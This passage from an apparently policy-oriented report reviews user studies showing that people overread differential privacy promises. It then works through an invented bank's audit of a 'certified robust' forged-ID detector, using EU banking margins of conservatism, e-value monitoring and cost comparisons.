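In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the media and academic work. Most didn't reveal whether the system was local or central. The researchers condensed the 76 into six short descriptions and ran two online surveys of US workers, with 2,424 respondents in total. Respondents imagined sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency group or their medical records with a research charity.

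In one survey, 1,216 people chose which possible leaks they wanted to know more about before deciding. About 60% chose leaks to other organisations and 52% chose leaks to hackers, but only 41% chose leaks through published charts. A typical central system prevents only leaks through charts, so many people would not be protected against the leaks they had asked about.

In the other survey, 1,208 people read either one of the descriptions or none, then judged whether various leaks could happen. One description stated that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". The table compares people who read that description with people who read none.

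| Possible leak | Does a typical central system prevent it? | Increase in the odds of expecting protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers | No | 2.6 times |
| Police with a court order | No | 1.9 times |
| An analyst at the organisation | No | 2.5 times |
| Other organisations that receive the data | No | 2.3 times |
| Published charts | Yes | 2.4 times |

These figures are changes in odds, so if 30% of people who saw no description expected protection from hackers, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share to about 53%. The five expectations would be correct in a local system, because the organisation never holds the exact data, but four of them are wrong in a central system.

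Oddly, naming well-known users of the technique, such as Apple and Uber, raised expectations about hackers and analysts but not clearly about charts, the one leak that both models prevent. The researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so a few of these effects may be due to chance. But 18 of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

None of the descriptions made people measurably more willing to share their data. Xiong and colleagues had found an increase in an earlier study, but they repeated the description to people who misunderstood it and excluded those who still misunderstood. Their participants therefore understood the promise better than ordinary customers would.

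### Odds or examples

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested whether people could understand ε itself. They put 963 US adults in the position of the employee with the unhelpful manager and varied ε between 0.1 and 4. One group read the odds in words, a second also saw a grid of icons, and a third saw ten sample reports, five for each choice the employee could make. Of the two comparison groups, one read about a survey with no privacy protection and the other read a general description of differential privacy that left out ε.

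The odds come from a simple rule. If the report is above one half, the manager concludes that the employee answered "no". If the employee didn't take part, the true count is 0, and the chance that noise pushes the report above one half is

½ e^(−ε/2).

With ε at 0.5, participants read that if they stayed out, 39 of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered "no", compared with 61 of 100 if they took part. The second figure is for an employee who does answer "no". With ε at 4, the figures were 7 and 93.

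Everyone except those who read the general description then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. The odds of a better score were 4.7 times higher for people who read the odds in words than for people who saw the sample reports, and 7.6 times higher for people who also saw the icons. People who saw the sample reports also did worse than people who read about no protection. The sample reports did worse partly because the questions asked about probabilities, which the odds explanations stated directly. With ε at 0.1, even a statistician would struggle to estimate those probabilities from ten noisy numbers. The result is good evidence against relying on a handful of examples to explain a probability, but weaker evidence that people who read the odds could apply them elsewhere.

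Compared with the general description, the odds explanations also made people more likely to feel that they had enough information, but no more confident that they understood the protection. All three explanations of ε made people more willing to share than the general description did. The sample reports increased willingness the most, although people understood them worst, so a company that judged its explanations by how many customers agreed would have chosen the wrong one. People did, however, become less willing to share as ε rose and the protection weakened.

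Later work has looked at what else to disclose. *Models Matter*, a follow-up study, examined how to explain the local and central models. Slides summarising it, published by USENIX (2023), link an explanation of where the noise is added with improved trust. For *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked experts what a privacy label should contain. The experts agreed on ε, δ and the parameters of other variants, and one called ε "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing them. That comparison works only if δ and the unit of privacy are the same. A label listing only these parameters would help auditors much more than customers.

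### Applying the findings to robustness claims

These experiments tested statements about privacy, not what people think "certified" or "robust" means for an AI system. The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that people read extra protections into a broad promise. A hospital manager who reads that an image classifier is "certified robust" may well assume that it will work on images from a new scanner, although the certificate covers only tiny changes to each pixel.

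This complicates one of NIST's own ideas, Near and Darais's suggestion that certification could tell non-experts a system is sound without requiring them to understand the details. In the 2021 survey, describing differential privacy as the "gold standard" nearly doubled the odds that people expected protection from hackers. An official seal might have the same effect, so a regulator should test its wording on the public before requiring it, and the seal should state what it doesn't cover.

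Odds are harder to use for robustness certificates. A company that adds noise to a count chooses the distribution of the noise, so it can calculate that 39 reports in 100 will mislead the manager. A classifier's developer can state certified accuracy in the same form, such as 74 test images in 100, but can't calculate how many future images will fall outside the certified radius. The developer therefore has no basis for giving "74 in 100" as an overall figure for real use, even though it would sound clear.

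The participants were also deciding whether to share their own data, while robustness claims mostly reach buyers, boards and regulators, who decide on other people's behalf. These readers may know more about statistics, but their budgets and deadlines make a reassuring reading attractive. A regulator could test how they interpret a claim by showing hospital buyers a draft and asking whether it covers situations such as a new scanner or a deliberately altered image.

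## Reading, auditing and reporting a guarantee: a worked example

This example uses an invented bank that opens accounts online. Customers photograph their identity cards with the bank's app, and the bank wants to buy software that detects forged cards. A vendor calls its detector "certified robust". The bank expects 200,000 applications a year, about 1,000 of them with forged cards.

All the figures for this bank and its detector are made up, but forged identity documents are a real threat. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground website that sold convincing fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents.

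### Rewriting the vendor's sentence

"Certified robust" leaves out nearly everything the bank needs to know. After some questions, the vendor agrees to a complete claim.

| Part of the claim | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, which takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each image |
| Property | The detector labels a forged card "forged" |
| Set | Printed copies and screen photographs of cards from 12 countries, taken in the bank's app, plus any later pixel changes with a total size below 0.5 |
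| Confidence | 99.9% for each certificate |
| Share certified | 96% of 1,000 test images of forged cards |
| False rejections | 3% of 500 genuine cards |
| Exclusions | Files submitted without using the camera, cards that somebody made or edited with generative AI, and cards from other countries |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if a listed condition changes |

The line on false rejections is necessary because a detector could catch every forgery by rejecting every card. Conversely, when Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, it rejected none of 136 genuine documents but accepted 37% of the forged images.

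Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to justify every exclusion. Here the vendor excluded some kinds of forgery because it had no examples of them to test. Such gaps are common, since none of the public datasets that Das and colleagues reviewed covers physical fakes, digital edits and fully AI-generated documents together. The vendor's reason is honest, but the bank still has to deal with the excluded forgeries.

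### Checking the proof and the code

The auditor recalculates several certificates from the vote counts and then asks which procedure the live service runs. Suppose the service saves time by voting over 100 copies instead of 10,000. At the vendor's noise level (σ = 0.25), even a unanimous vote of 100 supports a radius of less than 0.4, so no customer's image could get the advertised radius of 0.5. The vendor agrees to use 10,000 copies in the live service too, which takes about 100 times as much computing.

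For this step, the auditor needs the code, the documentation and a list of components from other suppliers, as well as the ability to send images to the detector and read the answers. The vendor has good reason to be careful about sharing the code, because forgers would like to see it. An independent laboratory could inspect it in confidence and publish a list of what it checked. If the vendor refuses even that, the bank should ignore the certificate and rely on its own tests.

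After the inspection, the auditor puts the chance of a remaining serious flaw at 2%. No data support that figure, so the auditor has to label it as a judgement.

### Comparing real forgeries with the set

The auditor next makes some forgeries and measures how far each one is from the genuine photograph. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, replacing the portrait might change a tenth of the 150,528 colour values by 0.2 each, a total distance of

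√15,053 × 0.2 ≈ 25.

Changing one digit in the date of birth might alter only 180 values by 0.5 each, a distance of √180 × 0.5, or about 6.7. Both changes are far outside the radius of 0.5.

The bank should be glad of this, because if a forgery were within the certified radius of a genuine card, the certificate would guarantee that the detector accepted it. The certificate is useful only around forgeries that the detector already catches, where it means that a forger can't get one accepted by invisibly changing its pixels.

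Most of the bank's protection therefore depends on how many forgeries the detector catches, which only testing can show. The vendor's 1,000 test images show only 250 forged cards, each photographed with four phones. Das and colleagues used four devices in the same way and warn that photographs of the same card are not independent. If the images were independent, 40 failures in 1,000 would give a failure rate of 4%, with a 95% upper limit of 5.2%. If all four photographs of a card succeed or fail together, the vendor effectively has 10 failures in 250, and the limit rises to 6.7%.

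### How many forgeries fall outside the set

The bank's fraud team has records of 200 forgeries from the past year, of which 40 (20%) were of excluded kinds. The 95% upper limit on that share is about 25%.

These records contain only forgeries that somebody noticed. Das and colleagues describe a search through 20,448 Canadian identity documents that found 276 forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. Detectors probably miss unfamiliar kinds of forgery most often, so the true share of excluded forgeries at the bank may be well above 20%. That share may also grow once forgers learn which detector the bank uses.

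### Looking for the easiest way through

The auditor then looks for the smallest departure from the set that makes the detector fail, measuring it by the effort and money a forger would need rather than by pixel distance. The auditor starts with the easiest edit, changing a single digit, and plans to go on to names, portraits and whole cards. Suppose the auditor makes this first edit to 50 genuine photographs and submits them as files, without using the camera, and 15 pass.

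Real detectors have similar weaknesses. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used generative tools to alter mock identity cards and found that leading detectors struggled to detect the altered cards. Das and colleagues report that in a later contest with 26 teams, no entry handled edits to small text fields when the forger had blended the edits smoothly into the background.

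Das and colleagues also tested nine publicly available models on AI-made cards printed on plastic. At their default settings, the models missed 24% to 37% of the forged images. When the researchers adjusted each model to miss only 1%, it rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents. Some of the nine, such as GPT-5, were old by the time of the test in June 2026, so newer models may do better.

Since forgers will reuse the edits that work, the auditor's rate of 15 in 50, or 30%, is too low for planning. The bank should assume that every excluded forgery passes.

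### Adding margins for doubt

Banks in the European Union already have a procedure for adding allowances for doubt to measured figures. It comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for the EU's bank supervisors. Under EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank that estimates how often its borrowers will default first corrects any known biases. It then adds a "margin of conservatism" with three parts:

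- Category A is for faulty data and methods, such as missing default dates.
- Category B is for changes in the bank or its surroundings, such as looser lending standards or a new law.
- Category C is for ordinary estimation error and must be above zero.

A bank with a best estimate of 2% might add 0.2 percentage points for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and use 2.7%. A higher estimate generally means the bank must hold more capital, so each doubt costs it money until it removes the cause. The bank must also have a plan to remove the cause, because the EBA doesn't accept a margin as a substitute for repairing the model.

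The same categories work for the detector.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Listed forgeries that pass | 4% | Measured |
| Sampling error (C) | + 2.7 points | Calculated from the test |
| False certificates | + 0.1 points | Proved, if the code is correct |
| Forgeries of excluded kinds | 20% | Measured |
| Sampling error (C) | + 5 points | Calculated from the records |
| Forgeries that nobody noticed (A) | + 5 points | Judged |
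| Forgers who change their methods (B) | + 10 points | Judged |
| Excluded forgeries that pass | 100% | Judged (30% in the audit) |
| Serious flaw in the proof or code | 2% | Judged |

With the margins, 6.8% of listed forgeries pass and 40% of all forgeries are of excluded kinds. Adding up the failures inside and outside the set gives an upper bound on the share of forgeries that pass:

0.60 × 6.8% + 0.40 × 100% + 2% ≈ 46%.

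The measured figures alone give 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 30%, or about 9%. The best estimate is that 92 of 1,000 forged cards a year pass, and the bound is 460, or 46%. Most of the difference comes from the judgement that every excluded forgery will pass. If 30% of them passed, as in the audit, the bound would be 18%.

The bound is a planning figure, not a forecast. Even if all the judgements are right, we can be only about 90% confident that both sampling limits hold, because each has up to a 5% chance of being too low.

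### Checking the judgements

EU rules on prudent valuation include a check on expert judgement that would be useful here. They apply when a bank has to value something it owns with a model because it has no reliable market price. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) requires the bank to compare plausible models and find a price at which it is 90% confident it could sell. Suppose ten equally credible models value a contract at €91 million, €92 million and so on up to €100 million, and the bank's accounts use €97 million. Nine of the ten models give at least €92 million, so the model-risk adjustment is €97 million minus €92 million, or €5 million.

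If the bank can't produce such a range, its experts set the adjustment. Once a year, the bank must apply the experts' method to a sample of models for which it does have a range, and compare the results. The auditor of the detector could do something similar by writing down a guess for the pass rate before seeing the test result of 4%. If the guess was 2%, the margins of 5 and 10 points that were set by judgment are probably too small as well.

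The regulation also has a harsh fallback for positions that none of its methods can handle. If a bank bought a bond for €80 million and now values it at €100 million, the fallback adjustment is the €20 million profit plus a quarter of the remaining €80 million, or €40 million. This gives the bank a strong reason to look for better evidence. Assuming that all excluded forgeries pass gives the vendor the same incentive, because it can lower the figure by testing its detector on them.

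However, a confidence level can make a judgement look like a measurement. EBA (2013) accepted that for most positions with uncertain values, nobody can achieve a stated level of certainty statistically. It kept the target level because it expected a common target to make banks more consistent. EBA (2024) was still proposing changes to reduce the differences between banks' adjustments.

### Limiting what the detector can approve

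Even with a bound of 46%, the detector may be worth buying. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of using a model by their expected cost. Its example is inspecting X-ray images of welds. A person can check every image for £350 each, a classifier can check them all, or a person can check only the welds that the classifier flags for possible serious damage. The cheapest option depends on how common each defect is. If cracks were the only defect, the mixed approach would be best overall only when more than 87% of the welds were sound.

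The bank can make the same comparison. Suppose a manual check costs €4 and a missed forgery costs the bank €2,000 on average. The bank could also rely on the detector alone only for basic accounts with a €500 limit, and have staff check the card before raising the limit. If 50,000 customers a year ask for a higher limit, those checks cost €200,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | If 92 forgeries pass | If 460 pass |
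|---|---|---|
| Staff check every card | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Detector alone | €184,000 | €920,000 |
| Detector with a €500 limit | €246,000 | €430,000 |

The table leaves out the vendor's fee and assumes that staff never make mistakes, which Di Francesco and colleagues also assume but call unrealistic. The limit costs €62,000 a year more than the detector alone if the best estimate is right, but saves €490,000 if the bound is right. Most boards would find that decision easy. The table also leaves out the harm to people whose identities the forgers steal, which a regulator should make the bank consider separately.

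### Monitoring the assumptions

The bound assumes that no more than 40% of forgeries are of excluded kinds. The bank wants to check this every time its fraud team confirms a forgery, but repeated checks produce false alarms. If it ran a new test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Statisticians avoid this problem with e-values, which measure evidence in a way that stays valid however often somebody looks. The bank starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.3 for each confirmed forgery of an excluded kind and by 0.8 for each listed one. If the excluded share is exactly 40%, the average factor is

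0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, and the bank can treat a score of 20 as an alarm. If the excluded share rises to 60%, the alarm comes after about 45 forgeries on average, which would take this bank nearly three months. A rise to 50% would take about nine months to detect.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses such scores to decide how much room a robot needs around obstacles. The bank could adapt one of the paper's examples to decide when to trust the detector again after a repair. Suppose the vendor retrains it to recognise edited digits, and the bank wants evidence that it now misses fewer than 10% of them. The score is multiplied by 1.05 for each forgery caught and by 0.55 for each one missed. It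 reaches 20 after 62 catches in a row, or after 74 catches and one miss. Checking continuously requires more catches than fixing the sample size beforehand and looking only once, which would take 29 without a miss.

Such evidence describes the past, so Trakas and colleagues require a lower failure rate in the test than they would accept in use. This leaves room for the rate to rise later.

Two other papers apply this kind of testing to AI models in use. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents a method that signals when a model is in danger of exceeding an acceptable risk level. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average loss since release has risen too far above its original level. Both methods still need good data. The bank's score includes only forgeries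 that somebody noticed, so staff should also examine a random sample of accepted cards every month. Once they have done this for long enough, the bank can reduce the category A margin.

If an assumption is weak, the bank can add a larger margin or set a tighter limit. If an assumption fails, the bank should suspend whatever part of the guarantee depends on it. The contract with the vendor could list these triggers:

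- The monitoring score reaches 20.
- The vendor changes the model, the voting procedure or the hardware.
- A listed country issues a new card design, in which case the suspension applies only to that country.
- The fraud team finds a cheap method that regularly gets listed forgeries accepted.
- Twelve months pass without a new audit.

During a suspension the detector can still flag suspicious cards, but only staff can approve an account.

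### What the procedure costs

Audits and margin calculations take time, and banks already complain about similar rules. One *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* calls the valuation process time-consuming and says that repeating it every month has little benefit. The European Banking Federation, a trade body, supports simpler rules for credit models in its *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper* (2026) but warns against "unintended conservatism". Banks naturally prefer smaller margins, but EBA (2026) also acknowledges that the work on categories A and B is not always proportionate to the risk, and it is considering an optional simpler method. It also finds that banks calculate category C so differently that their results are hard to compare.

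Triggers can also create too much work. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), so many changes to credit models counted as "material" that they strained supervisors' resources. A trigger should therefore require new tests only of the assumptions that a change affects. Banks that use the same detector could share one audit of the vendor's proof, code and tests. Each bank would then have to estimate only its own share of excluded forgeries.

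False alarms burden customers. With a 3% false rejection rate, the detector flags about 6,000 genuine cards a year and, at the best estimate, about 900 forged ones, so nearly nine in ten of the people it flags are honest. The bank could reduce its margin for missed forgeries by making the detector stricter, but it would then flag even more honest customers. An examiner should always look at the two error rates together.

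The hardest problem is that firms may state only the assumptions they can easily defend. The vendor could write a page about camera quality and never mention generative AI. Margins can make this worse, because a firm that admits a doubt has to accept a larger margin. The EBA's guidelines reduce the problem by requiring banks to consider faults found by validators, internal auditors and outside reviewers, so the developers don't control the list. In this example, the bank also treats every forgery that the claim doesn't explicitly cover as excluded, so the vendor gains nothing by leaving out AI. A supervisor could also impose a larger margin for an assumption that someone else discovers than for one the firm declared.

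### Three versions of the result

The examiner has to be able to repeat the calculation, so the first version keeps the conditions and separates data from judgement:

> Version 3.2, with votes over 10,000 copies, missed 10 of 250 forged cards of the listed kinds (95% upper limit 6.7%). We count a card as missed if the system caught it but could not certify the result against pixel changes below 0.5. The system rejected 3% of genuine cards. Of 200 known forgeries, 20% were of excluded kinds, but we assume a share of 40%. Of the 20 percentage points we added, 15 are judgement. We also assume that all excluded forgeries pass, although only 15 of 50 did in our test. We put the chance of a serious flaw in the proof or code at 2%, which is also a judgement. Our upper bound on the share of forgeries missed is 46%. This bound lapses after 12 months or when any listed trigger occurs, whichever is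 first.

The board has to decide how to use the detector:

> About 1,000 people a year will probably try to open accounts with forged cards. Our best estimate is that the detector will miss about 90 of them, but it could miss up to 460 if forgers switch to AI-edited files. We recommend a €500 limit on new accounts until staff have checked the card. This costs about €62,000 a year more than relying on the detector alone if our best estimate is right, and saves about €490,000 in the worst case. Neither figure includes the harm to people whose identities are stolen. If monitoring shows that forgers are switching, staff will take over all approvals.

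The public version leaves out the word "certified", because experiments with privacy promises found that people read extra protections into broad claims. It names the weak point without describing the edit that gets through. The bank should still try the wording on some customers first:

> We use software to check photographs of identity cards. It wrongly flags about 3 in 100 genuine cards. If it flags yours, our staff will check it before we decide. The software also misses some forged cards, especially ones made or edited with AI, so new accounts have a €500 limit until our staff have checked the card. If you think somebody has opened an account in your name, you can tell us and we will freeze it while we investigate.
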